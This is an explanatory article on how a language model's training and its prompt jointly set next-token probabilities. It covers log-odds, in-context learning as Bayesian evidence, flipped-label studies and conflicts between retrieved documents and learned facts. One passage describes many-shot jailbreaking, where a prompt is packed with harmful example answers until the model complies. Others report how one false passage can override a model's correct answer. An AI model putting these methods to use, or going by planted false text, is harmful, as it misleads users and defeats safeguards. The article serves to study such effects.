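# How Learned Tendencies and Prompt Cues Jointly Determine a Language Model's Next Token

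## How do training and the prompt combine in the choice of one token?

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and returns a probability for each token that could come next. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until the reply is complete. The model's weights and the prompt together determine the probabilities. The weights are billions of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed during use. The prompt is all the text the model receives at each step, including any reply so far.

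A learned tendency is what a model's training makes it likely to produce unless something in the prompt makes another output more likely. A cue is anything in the prompt that shifts the probabilities, whether or not it reads as an instruction. Often the two favour the same token, so nobody notices their separate effects. They conflict when, for example, a company's instructions forbid bullet points but the model's training strongly favours them.

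### From text to one token

Models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English mostly splits into whole words, while other languages split more finely. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in a German sentence of 12 words. The network computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results, so that every probability is positive and they add up to 1.

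Jurafsky and Martin work through an example of this with the prompt "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

A decoding method then picks one token from these probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same text every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so "the" would be chosen a third of the time. Most systems sample, usually with a setting called temperature, a number that divides all the logits before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95. Temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution instead. Because of sampling, two replies can differ even when the weights and the prompt are the same. A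 single reply is therefore poor evidence that a cue did or didn't work, and careful experimenters measure the probabilities themselves or collect many replies.

The chosen token is added to the prompt before the model chooses the next one. After "all" is added, "the" becomes the most likely next token, with a probability of 0.77. An unlikely token drawn early in a reply can therefore change everything after it.

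### Where learned tendencies come from

In pretraining, the first of two broad training stages, the model predicts the next token over enormous quantities of text, mostly from the web. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the correct token more probable. The model learns grammar, facts and habits through this same procedure, which doesn't distinguish between them. In Jurafsky and Martin's examples, a model could learn a fact from "The square root of 4 is 2", and could learn to associate professors with male pronouns if "The professor said that he" were repeated often enough.

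The result is a base model, and base models are bad at doing what people ask. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, an early GPT model produced another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. This was a reasonable prediction because many documents contain lists of similar exercises, and the model continued the prompt as if it were one of those lists.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first train it on a large set of instructions paired with good responses, again by next-token prediction. They then show it pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, and adjust the weights to make the preferred kind more probable. Many models also go through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct responses to problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. The resulting model, usually called an instruct model,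 has learned tendencies from both pretraining and post-training. Pretraining largely determines what it predicts about the world, while post-training shapes much of its manner, including its helpfulness, refusals, and frequent use of certain formats.

### What counts as a cue

A chat model's input is usually much longer than the question the user types. It starts with a system prompt, which whoever deploys the model writes to govern its replies. The system prompt for Anthropic's Claude is thousands of tokens long. The user's message follows and may include documents. The software also pastes search results and the output of other programs into the same text. The prompt may also contain examples of the task with answers filled in. Researchers call each example a shot, and they call the resulting change in behaviour in-context learning because it happens without changing the weights and disappears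 when the conversation ends. The words the model has already produced come last.

The network receives all of this as one sequence of tokens. Special markers show where the system prompt ends and the user's message begins, but the markers are tokens too, and any extra authority the text they mark has must come from training.

A cue can affect the next token without being a request. One of Jurafsky and Martin's sample prompts offers two answers, labelled (P) and (N), and ends with an opening parenthesis. That one character makes P and N far more probable than any other continuation.

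Prompt cues can produce some of the same behaviour as post-training. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe how developers can get a rudimentary assistant from a base model by presenting the user's request as the next turn in a dialogue. One early version placed fourteen conversations with a helpful assistant before the request. Post-training makes that character, the Assistant persona, the default speaker, so the prompt no longer has to include those conversations. Helpful behaviour in a transcript is therefore not enough to establish whether it came from the weights or from the prompt.

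### Inside the network

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, anywhere from a dozen to a hundred or so. Each layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward network. They add their outputs to a running sum, and there is one such sum for every token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, popularised the name residual stream for it and the habit of treating it as the channel through which the layers communicate. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the whole computation in two lines, which in words are:

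- stream after a layer = stream before it + attention output + feed-forward output
- next-token probabilities = softmax(unembedding matrix × normalised final stream)

The unembedding matrix holds one row of weights per vocabulary token, and multiplying it by the final stream yields the logits.

Attention heads carry information from earlier positions to the current one. At each position, a head computes a "query" vector and compares it with a "key" vector from every position up to and including that one. The better a position's key matches the query, the more of that position's "value" vector the head copies. In the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", Jurafsky and Martin show attention at "it" falling mostly on "chicken" and "road", the two things "it" could refer to.

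A feed-forward network works on one position at a time, without access to the others, and holds much of what the model memorised in training. According to *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), the residual stream is the only channel between components, across layers and across positions, so a cue near the start of a long prompt can affect the next token only if attention heads bring it forward. They have to bring it to the last position, because the model reads the next token from the logits there. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) notes that this is the only position with access to the entire input.

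Very small transformers make it easy to see how training and the prompt combine. Elhage and colleagues show that a model with no layers can only learn which token tends to follow the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack". With one layer of attention heads, the model can also use pairs of tokens. A head at the current token B attends to an earlier token A and raises the logit of a third token C. A and B come from the prompt, and the tendency for them to favour C together is stored in the weights. Elhage and colleagues studied only models with at most two layers and no feed-forward networks, so this is far from a full account of a modern assistant, but large models add up their components' outputs in the same way.

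### Why neither acts alone

A token can't be divided into a share that came from the weights and a share that came from the prompt, because the weights determine what effect the prompt has, and even a "default" answer is a response to some prompt. The weights produce the queries, keys and values that determine whether an attention head picks up a cue, and they also determine how the cue then changes the logits. The moon-landing request is the same string of words for a base model and an instruct model, but it raises the probability of another exercise in the base model and of an explanation in the instruct model.

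Researchers can measure how a model's output changes when they change the prompt and hold the weights fixed, or change the weights and hold the prompt fixed.

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) examines how changing the weights affects token choice. An instruct model writes an answer, always taking its most probable token. At each position, the base model it was trained from gets the same preceding text, and the instruct model's token is looked up in the base model's ranking. Post-training has not changed the top choice if the token ranks first, and the position counts as shifted if the token ranks below third. Only a small set of positions shifted this much. *Nudging* (2024) made a similar comparison with Llama-2-70b, Gemma-2-27b and OLMo-7b, and found that base and instruct models disagree more often where the base model is uncertain. The kind of post-training also matters. In *The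 Imitation Game* (2026), training on sample answers shifted tokens more broadly than a reinforcement-learning method did, and the shifted tokens included many formatting words.

The small number of shifted positions shows only where the two models differ when both are given the instruct model's text. At every position, the base model's input includes everything the instruct model has written so far, and the first half of a helpful answer strongly cues the second. If the base model had written its own answer from the start, it might have produced something very different, such as another exercise about gravity. This result therefore doesn't show that post-training changes little.

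### What a cue is worth

Log-odds are easier to use than probabilities for comparing influences. The softmax probabilities of two candidate tokens, A and B, have the same denominator, so dividing one by the other cancels it and leaves e raised to the difference between their logits. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio, so they equal the difference between the logits.

Suppose training has made the model favour token A over token B by 2 logits. The odds are e², about 7.4 to 1, so A has 88% of the two tokens' combined probability. If a cue in the prompt then lowers A's logit by 3 relative to B's, A falls 1 logit behind and its share drops to 27%. Under greedy decoding, the model switches from A to B.

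If A instead starts with a lead of 8, the same cue cuts the lead to 5, and A's share falls from 99.97% to 99.33%.

| A's lead before the cue | A's share before | A's share after a cue worth 3 logits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 logits | 88% | 27% |
| 4 logits | 98% | 73% |
| 8 logits | 99.97% | 99.33% |

The cue shifts the log-odds by the same amount in every row, multiplying the odds in favour of B by about 20. In the last case, with the 8-logit lead, this raises B from roughly one draw in 3,000 to one in 150. Someone reading a few dozen replies would probably conclude that the cue had done nothing, but B would turn up regularly in a service that answers millions of questions.

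An instruction that succeeds 5% of the time may be at least as strong a cue as one that succeeds 90% of the time, if it has to overcome a stronger learned tendency. Temperature also affects these percentages, because halving it doubles every difference between logits.

The worked example assumes that a cue shifts the logits by the same amount however far ahead the competing token starts. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested something close to this assumption, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They put up to 128 examples of answers from a particular personality in the prompt, asked the model whether it would say various statements, and measured the logits for "Yes" and "No". Their formula for the log-odds adds a constant for the model's starting tendency to a term that grows with the number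 of examples (and a third term for direct changes to the activations). The formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's probabilities on held-out data, averaged over five personalities.

This is strong evidence that the effects add in log-odds, though the fits were to averages over many prompts and the choices were between two options. A particular sentence won't necessarily add 3 logits wherever it appears, because the rest of the prompt can change what the sentence means and therefore how large its effect is.

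### Three ways to measure influence

The simplest method is to run one model with and without a cue and record how the logits or the replies change. This works on any model, including commercial ones with private weights. It shows how much a cue matters but not how the network uses it. Adding a sentence also changes the prompt's length and vocabulary, so good experiments include a control sentence with similar length and vocabulary but without the instruction.

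Researchers with access to the weights can also change the activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs, without changing the text. They might copy part of the residual stream from a run on one prompt into a run on another, or add a fixed steering vector to the stream. If the answer changes, the edit was enough to change it, though ordinary text might never produce those activations.

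Ablation means switching off a component, such as a single attention head, to see whether the behaviour depends on it. The running sum makes this easy, since the researcher only has to delete one term or replace it with an average. The result is harder to interpret, because later layers receive the altered sum and change their own outputs, sometimes making up for the loss. Removing a head that contributes to a choice can therefore leave the answer unchanged.

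## How many examples in a prompt does it take to overcome a learned tendency?

A few examples can be enough, but some tendencies persist after dozens. Bigelow and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct began answering like an unusual persona after only a few examples of such answers, while smaller models often needed more. In their log-odds formula, which comes from probability theory, training supplies a prior, meaning how probable each behaviour is before the model reads any examples, and the examples supply evidence. If this account is right, researchers can calculate how many examples it takes to overcome a given tendency.

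### Examples as evidence

Xie, Liang and colleagues developed an early form of the account in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). They started from the fact that documents are consistent. Short biographies, for example, tend to go from name to nationality to occupation, so a model that infers the type of document will predict the next word better. They call this hidden type the document's latent concept.

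One of their prompts contains "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", then ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, an early OpenAI base model, gives the highest probability to "Polish". On this account, the model had already learned that Curie was Polish, and the two examples only had to show that the next word should be a nationality.

Mathematically, the model's prediction is an average of what every concept would predict, weighted by each concept's prior probability times the probability of the prompt under that concept. Each additional example multiplies every concept's weight by another factor, so if a concept fits the examples slightly worse than the right one, its share of the average shrinks exponentially with the number of examples.

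Xie and colleagues proved that the predictions converge on those of the right concept, provided it differs enough from its rivals. The difference has to outweigh the noise created by stringing unrelated examples together, which produces sequences that are rare in ordinary training documents, such as "German" followed directly by "Mahatma Gandhi". The proof applies to a model that has learned its training distribution perfectly, and the experiments used networks trained on a small artificial dataset. Next-token prediction can therefore produce this behaviour, but a particular assistant may work differently.

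Bigelow and colleagues took the account to real assistants by cutting the concepts down to two, a target persona and everything else. Bayes' rule then becomes a sum:

- log-odds after the examples = log-odds before them + log(probability of the examples under the persona ÷ their probability otherwise)

The prior, *b*, is the log-odds before the examples, and it is negative for any behaviour that training has made unlikely. Bigelow and colleagues assume that each example that doesn't fit a hypothesis lowers its log-probability by a fixed amount. All *N* of their examples fit the persona and not its rival, so only the rival's log-probability falls, and the other term, the evidence, should be proportional to *N*.

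### Why later examples count for less

Language models don't accumulate evidence that fast. Earlier studies of long prompts had found that a model's surprise at the *n*th example (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that example's answer) falls roughly as A/n^α, where A and α are constants. Bigelow and colleagues use this curve to discount the evidence, so that the *n*th example adds A/n^α instead of a fixed amount. For α between 0 and 1, the total over *N* examples is approximately

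- A/1^α + A/2^α + … + A/N^α ≈ γN^(1−α), where γ = A/(1−α)

If α is 0.5, 16 examples carry four times the evidence of one, and 64 carry eight times. This makes some intuitive sense, since after fifty answers from a narcissist, a model already predicts that the next will be similar. But the exponent is an ad hoc addition to the theory, based on how models behave. Bayes' rule justifies adding the prior to the evidence, but an ideal observer using it to compare two fixed hypotheses would gain as much from the fifty-first independent example as from the first.

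The complete formula has one more term, for steering:

- log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here *m* is the strength of the steering and *a* is its effect per unit. Steering works like a change of prior, because it moves the log-odds by the same amount however many examples the prompt contains. The probability of the persona's answer is σ(log-odds), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). (The paper's equations disagree about a sign here. One applies σ to the log-odds and a later one to their negative, which under the usual definition would make the persona less likely with every example. An appendix uses σ for 1/(1 + e^z), which explains the later equation.)

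The persona overtakes the default when its probability reaches 50%, which is where the log-odds equal zero. Setting the formula to zero and solving for *N* gives the crossover, N*:

- γN^(1−α) = −(am + b)
- N* = [−(am + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

This only applies when am + b is negative. Otherwise the persona is already ahead, or level, with no examples at all.

This example uses made-up values, b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, to compare no steering with steering worth +2.

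| Examples | Log-odds, no steering | Probability | Probability with steering worth +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 2% | 12% |
| 4 | −2 | 12% | 50% |
| 16 | 0 | 50% | 88% |
| 64 | 4 | 98% | 99.8% |

Steering reduces the number of examples needed to reach the crossover from 16 to 4. A tendency twice as strong as the original (b = −8 instead of −4) would need 64 examples, because with this α the number needed grows with the square of b. At b = −4, four examples cover half the log-odds distance to the crossover but raise the probability only to 12%.

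The shape of this curve matters for safety. In many-shot jailbreaking, an attacker fills a long prompt with examples of an assistant giving harmful answers. A model can seem resistant to this attack at shorter prompt lengths, then start to comply over a fairly narrow range of longer ones. Bigelow and colleagues propose using the crossover formula to predict where that range lies.

The formula also implies that enough examples will overcome any tendency, because it assumes that α is below 1, which makes N^(1−α) grow without limit. If α were above 1, the total contribution of the examples would stay below a fixed limit, and no number of examples would overcome a strong enough tendency.

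### How well the formula fits

The five personas were psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. The persona's answer was "Yes" for half of the statements in each set and "No" for the other half, so a model couldn't match the persona just by learning to agree. Bigelow and colleagues tested 25 numbers of examples, from 0 to 128, and drew 100 random sequences of examples for each. They fitted the formula's four constants separately for each persona and model, using 725 averages each time.

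Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct matched the Llama model's held-out correlation of 0.98, and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct reached 0.97. Predicted and observed crossovers correlated at 0.97 in the Llama and Gemma models and 0.91 in the Qwen model. The fit was weaker, at 0.87, for traits that the model displays readily without examples, such as an interest in science.

Reproducing 725 numbers this closely with four constants is impressive, but the held-out test was easier than it sounds because Bigelow and colleagues withheld only particular steering strengths and fitted the formula to neighbouring strengths at every number of examples. The result shows that the formula interpolates well between steering strengths, but not that somebody could measure a model's answers with up to eight examples and forecast its answers with 128, which predicting a jailbreak would require.

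The fits also use averages over those 100 sequences, so they don't show how much individual prompts vary. An average of 50% could mean that every prompt leaves the model evenly split, or that half the prompts overcome its learned tendency completely and the other half barely weaken it.

The steering term applies more narrowly. Steering had no clear effect in Phi-4-mini-instruct. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that this model may represent personas in a form that a fixed vector can't shift, that it may not represent them distinctly, or that building the vectors from the difference between average activations on two sets of prompts may have failed to capture them. In the models where steering worked, very large vectors pushed the answers back towards 50% even after many examples.

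The formula also covers only two competing concepts. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) extends it to any number of hypotheses about what generated the text in the prompt, each with its own prior, rate of evidence and crossover. It proposes that more complex hypotheses have lower priors. This would make *b* partly predictable in advance, whereas Bigelow and colleagues have to estimate it from the same curves the formula is meant to explain.

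### Teaching a model that good means bad

Flipped labels are a harder test than personas. Suppose every example in a prompt labels a glowing film review "negative" and a scathing one "positive". The examples then conflict with the words' ordinary meanings.

Wei, Lu and colleagues (2023) ran this test in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, using six two-way classification tasks and 16 examples of each class. They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the flipped examples perfectly would get 0%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, and Google's PaLM went as low as 31%. The original GPT-3 models, including the largest at roughly 175 billion parameters, fell no further than about 50%, the score expected from guessing.

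Larger models within each family followed the flipped labels more readily, although they presumably also had stronger associations with the words. Size must therefore have increased the influence of the examples more than it strengthened those associations. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) found the same pattern with a total of 16 examples, in models with and without instruction tuning.

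Instruction tuning had the opposite effect. Flan-PaLM, the version of PaLM trained to follow instructions, never scored below chance when the labels were flipped. Yet when Wei and colleagues replaced the labels with the meaningless words "foo" and "bar", Flan-PaLM outperformed PaLM, by 9.6% at the 8-billion-parameter size. The training made the models better at learning a new mapping but worse at giving up an old one. In the formula, γ rose and *b* fell further, with the larger change in *b*.

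*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) draws the much stronger conclusion that a few examples can't override the meaning of a label at all in small models. Its main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero across eight models of 1 to 12 billion parameters and thousands of predictions.

But that rate had to be zero, because it counts only answers that match both the true label and the flipped label, and those two labels differ for every input. A model that followed the flipped examples perfectly would also have scored zero.

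The paper's other measurements are more useful. These are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before any examples and after eight flipped ones:

| Task | Accuracy, no examples | Accuracy, 8 flipped examples | Answers matching the flipped label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 90.4% | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 92.4% | 48.4% | 51.6% |
| News topics (AG News) | 76.0% | 43.9% | 20.8% |
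| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 40.6% | 71.6% | 28.4% |

On film reviews, eight examples moved the model from almost always giving the true label to giving the flipped one about half the time. The model may have been confused and guessing, or eight examples may fall in the middle of a crossover from true labels to flipped ones. The prompts made flipping harder because they opened with an ordinary instruction to classify the review as positive or negative, which cues the usual meanings of those words.

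On the duplicate-question task, eight flipped examples raised accuracy by 31 points, which fits neither reading. Even wrongly labelled examples can show a model something useful about a task, perhaps what the inputs look like or what form the answer should take. The formula leaves this out because it has only one term for evidence.

More examples would help to tell confusion from a crossover. Bigelow and colleagues tried this with sentences from financial news, rotating three labels (positive, neutral and negative) so that each took another's meaning. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned the rotated labels, though it needed substantially more examples than for the personas. The formula's predictions correlated with the model's answers at 0.96. The table above is for the same model, so the eight examples used there were probably too few.

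Even smaller models provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, gave seven models of about a billion parameters up to 32 flipped examples, and all seven matched the flipped labels more often than they had with no examples. This doesn't prove that any of them came to give the flipped label more often than the true one, because a model that starts out giving the true label nearly every time would also score higher on flipped labels if the examples only reduced it to guessing.

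Some evidence also suggests that the labels' old meanings never quite go away. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023), LLaMA and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with flipped labels than with ordinary ones, even when the prompt held as many examples as would fit. That could mean α is too high for any number of examples to overcome, or only that the prompts were too short. Changing the weights is more reliable. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) swapped "Yes" and "No" in a task about whether a series of steps leads back to its starting point. The model did badly with examples alone and significantly better with fine-tuning.

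The two influences can also be measured separately. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes prompts with twelve examples each, in one version with natural labels such as "animal" and "food" and in another with the two labels exchanged. The model's margin is the logit of the label that the examples favour minus the logit of the other label. With natural labels, the examples and the words' meanings favour the same label, so the margin is R + P, where R is the part that follows the examples and P is the part that follows the meanings. With exchanged labels, they favour opposite labels, so the margin is R − P. Half the sum of the two margins is therefore R, and half the difference is P.

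R was between 2.7 and 2.9 logits in the three models tested, which came from the Qwen, SmolLM3 and Llama families. At those values, twelve examples would override a word meaning with a strength of 2 logits but not one with a strength of 4.

### When the examples disagree, or come in a different order

The formula ignores the order of the examples, and its likelihood rule weights them equally. Experiments with conflicting examples show that models are sensitive to order and weight examples unequally.

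Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, tested models on two tasks they could only guess at without examples, so learned tendencies gave little help. In one, the model had to infer an unstated arithmetic operation. In the other, it had to learn invented words, such as "blimontar glemorax" for "red hat". Corrupting one example out of as many as eight lowered accuracy by an average of 16 percentage points across four models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and by 58 points in the worst case.

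On the arithmetic task, when corrupting an example turned a right answer into a wrong one, Qwen3-4B had used the corrupted example's operation 81% of the time. Bayesian updating could explain some loss of accuracy from one contrary example if the evidence for the majority rule was weak to begin with. It is harder to explain why corrupting an example in some positions lowered accuracy more than in others, since the examples were interchangeable.

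*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) reports a more extreme case in six base models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters. All eight examples in the prompt were labeled "cat", and the test item described a dog ("barks, fetches sticks"). Accuracy was 12% or less in every model, compared with 51% to 86% when the examples used both labels equally. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 42% with seven "cat" labels and one "dog" label, and 0% with eight "cat" labels. Adding one corrective example just before the question raised accuracy from 0% to 100%, while the same example at the start of the prompt had no effect.

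Liu argues that this behaviour is inconsistent with Xie and colleagues' Bayesian account. When the examples had a mix of nonsense labels ("foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb"), models put 42% to 67% of the probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu reasons that such labels fit no coherent concept, so a Bayesian model should have ignored them and gone back to sensible answers.

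This argument isn't decisive, because "the answer is always one of these odd words" is also a hypothesis, and eight examples support it well. But someone who can add hypotheses after seeing the results can explain almost anything, so the account no longer yields predictions. Liu's finding about position is the stronger objection, because an exact Bayesian observer who treats examples as interchangeable would give the same answer whatever order they came in.

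*LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) accepts that sensitivity to the order of examples breaks exact Bayesian updating, but shows that a model's total prediction error can still stay close to a Bayesian observer's. This is consistent with the fits of Bigelow and colleagues, who averaged over randomly drawn sequences, which smooths out the effects of order. The formula reasonably predicts how a model will respond on average across many prompts with 16 examples each, but it may be badly wrong about any one of them, particularly if the last example disagrees with the rest.

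### The same answer with different evidence behind it

A model's current answer also doesn't show how easily new evidence will change it. If a coin has landed heads once in two tosses, or 20 times in 40, the best estimate of the chance of heads on the next toss is 50%. One more head raises the first estimate to 60% but the second only to 51%, assuming that every possible bias of the coin was equally likely at the start.

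Bigelow and colleagues' formula already allows for something like this. In the made-up example above, the probability is 12% with four examples and no steering, and also with no examples and steering worth +2. Adding twelve examples would raise the probability to 50% in the first case and 81% in the second, because the earliest examples count most and the first case already includes four.

In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that models weigh the same evidence differently depending on how it is presented, which the formula doesn't allow for. They showed nine open-weight models, of 8 to 397 billion parameters, the results of 64 coin tosses, either as a record of every toss or as a summary of the numbers of heads and tails. An ideal observer would treat the two identically. The researchers then added new tosses and used the change in each model's estimates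 to calculate how many observations the original tosses counted as. The 64 tosses counted as between 20 and 53 observations when presented as a record, and between 9 and 151 as a summary. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest.

They also compared the two more directly in six of the models, by choosing records and summaries that produced nearly equal estimates and then adding the same sixteen tosses to both. In four models, the estimate based on the summary moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the one based on the record. In Qwen3.8-27B, the estimate based on the record moved 2.5 times as far as the one based on the summary, and in Qwen3-32B the two moved about equally.

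The wording of the question also mattered. When the prompt told the models to assume a particular probability of heads, four of them revised it if asked for the probability of heads on the next toss, but none did if asked how many heads to expect in a hundred tosses. A crossover measured with one layout of examples and one question may therefore not hold for other layouts or questions.

The contrast was sharper when Li and colleagues steered the models by adding a vector to the activations once, at the end of a record, to make them answer as if they had seen more heads. After sixteen new tosses, at most 12% of the change remained in Llama-3.1-8B and 24% in Qwen3-8B, compared with 42% and 43% when the change came from a genuine difference between records. A neutral passage of the same length left the steered answer in place, so the new tosses, rather than the added distance, had undone it.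 Qwen3.8-27B was an exception and kept the steered change about as well as one produced by real evidence.

Bigelow and colleagues applied their steering vectors continuously, and Li and colleagues confirm that this kind of steering adds a constant to the log-odds that evidence doesn't remove. The term a·m therefore describes continuous steering but not steering applied only once.

Li and colleagues propose that these models keep no running count of their evidence but recompute it from the text each time they answer. Steering a model once adds no text, so the model has nothing to find when it looks back. They tested the idea by having models reason before answering, which puts the counts into the text. When Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-122B first wrote out the old and new totals, 64 tosses counted as between 58 and 67 in either form. If a model miscounted, its answer followed the wrong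 total.

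## When a document contradicts what a model learned, which does the model follow?

Models usually follow the document, provided it reads well and nothing else in the prompt supports the learned answer. One false sentence can be enough to change the answer, whereas overturning a learned tendency with examples can take dozens of them. Systems that give a model search results depend on this behaviour, because the results may be newer than the training data. The same behaviour allows a false web page to displace a correct answer.

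Researchers often report a context-following rate, which is how often a model gives the prompt's answer instead of the one it learned when the two conflict. Published rates vary widely, partly because experimenters create the conflict in different ways.

### Swapped names and fluent passages

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) swapped names in passages to contradict what a model had learned. They trained a version of Google's T5 to answer questions using a retrieved passage. In a passage about the United States declaring war on Germany in 1917, they changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" and asked whom the US fought in the First World War. The model still answered "Germany". They counted only questions the model had answered correctly with the original text. Models trained on Google search queries gave the learned answer up to 20%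 of the time, and models trained on questions about news articles did so up to 75% of the time.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that swapped names were too easy to spot, so they had ChatGPT write a whole new passage supporting each false answer. (This is a different Xie from the one who proposed the Bayesian account of examples.) One passage names Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France and mentions a royal palace there and a listing on the government's website. When ChatGPT was given two such passages and no others, it kept its learned answer only 3.7% of the time and otherwise followed the text. The eight models they tested kept between 1.7% and 15.8% of their learned answers on the same set of questions.

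Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, list the result of the earlier of these two studies next to their own. In that study, the model kept the learned answer 17% of the time, gave the substituted name 47% of the time, and gave some other answer the remaining 36% of the time. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, misreads the 47% as how often models ignored the document, and presents the study as contradicting the other, in which models followed the document 96% of the time.

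Both studies also report a memorization ratio, which leaves out those other answers:

- memorization ratio = learned answers ÷ (learned answers + document's answers)

By this measure, the gap is between 27% and 3.7%, which is still large but only about half the size of the gap that Jeripity Venkata set out to explain.

Whether a model follows a contradicting document depends partly on the quality of the text. Xie, Zhang and colleagues tested the same models on fluent passages and on passages with swapped names, and the models that accepted the fluent passages often rejected the swapped names. In one passage they changed "Washington D.C." to "London", but the text still mentioned the USA and the Washington Monument, so it contained cues for both answers. ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C."

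Training also affects whether a model follows the document. Chen and colleagues repeated the name swaps with a T5-based system that reads many retrieved passages at once. Its memorization ratio was 14.1% when they trained and tested it with one passage, and 3.6% with a hundred. They explain that with more passages, the answer was nearly always somewhere in the text during training, so the model learned to copy it from there. Jeripity Venkata instead attributes the difference to the volume of evidence in the prompt, but this can't be the main reason, because a version trained with 50 passages and tested with only one had a ratio of 0.4%.

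Longpre and colleagues produced the same effect deliberately by adding passages with swapped names to the training data. This cut the ratio from 27.1% to 1.9% on test questions whose answers had also appeared in training. So following the document is itself partly a learned tendency.

### Three kinds of conflict

Jeripity Venkata argues that researchers have been comparing three different situations, which the paper calls regimes, and that a different factor matters most in each:

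- **A document alone.** The model sees one document and a question, and the quality of the document matters most.
- **A document against an active memory.** The learned answer is also in the prompt, perhaps because the model has already given it. How well the model knows the fact then matters most.
- **An instruction about sources.** The prompt tells the model whether to use the document or its own knowledge, and this instruction matters most.

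In experiments by Xie, Zhang and colleagues, ChatGPT's memorization ratio was 3.7% and GPT-4's was 8.9% when the models saw two passages opposing the learned answer and none supporting it. With one passage on each side, the ratios were 43.0% and 65.4%. The researchers call this confirmation bias, but that may be too harsh. Two passages of equal strength would cancel out, so the answer would depend on the prior, as in the log-odds formula for examples.

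Another of their results is harder to explain by cancellation. Cutting the opposing passage to a bare statement of its answer reduced the share of replies that followed it from 56.7% to 18.8%. Removing the same kind of detail from the supporting passage made almost no difference, with ChatGPT giving the learned answer 43.9% of the time instead of 42.7%. The order of the passages also mattered for at least some models. Llama-2-7B had a ratio of 33.3% when the supporting passage came first and 82.8% when it came last.

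### Tests on five recent models

Jeripity Venkata tested the three situations on five assistants with 9,970 requests. Most requests used 450 questions from PopQA, a collection of factual questions such as who directed a film or wrote a book. Each model first answered every question with no document. In the next test, the question followed one false sentence that named a wrong answer of the same type, such as another director.

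To test an active memory, the prompt reproduced the first exchange, with the model's own answer in it, then announced that a new source disagreed, gave the false sentence and asked again. A final test used 100 questions and told the models which source to use. These are the context-following rates:

| Model | False sentence alone | After the model's own answer | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
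| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |

The instruction had the largest effect in four of the five models. When told to use only the document, all five followed the false sentence essentially every time. Gemini hardly resisted the false sentence after giving its own answer but resisted it well when told to use its own knowledge, so its usual deference doesn't mean that it has lost access to what it learned. The instruction to use its own knowledge also warned that the document might contain errors, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

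DeepSeek's 53.4% is low partly because it kept its first answer and partly because it hedged, giving neither answer in about a quarter of its replies in that test.

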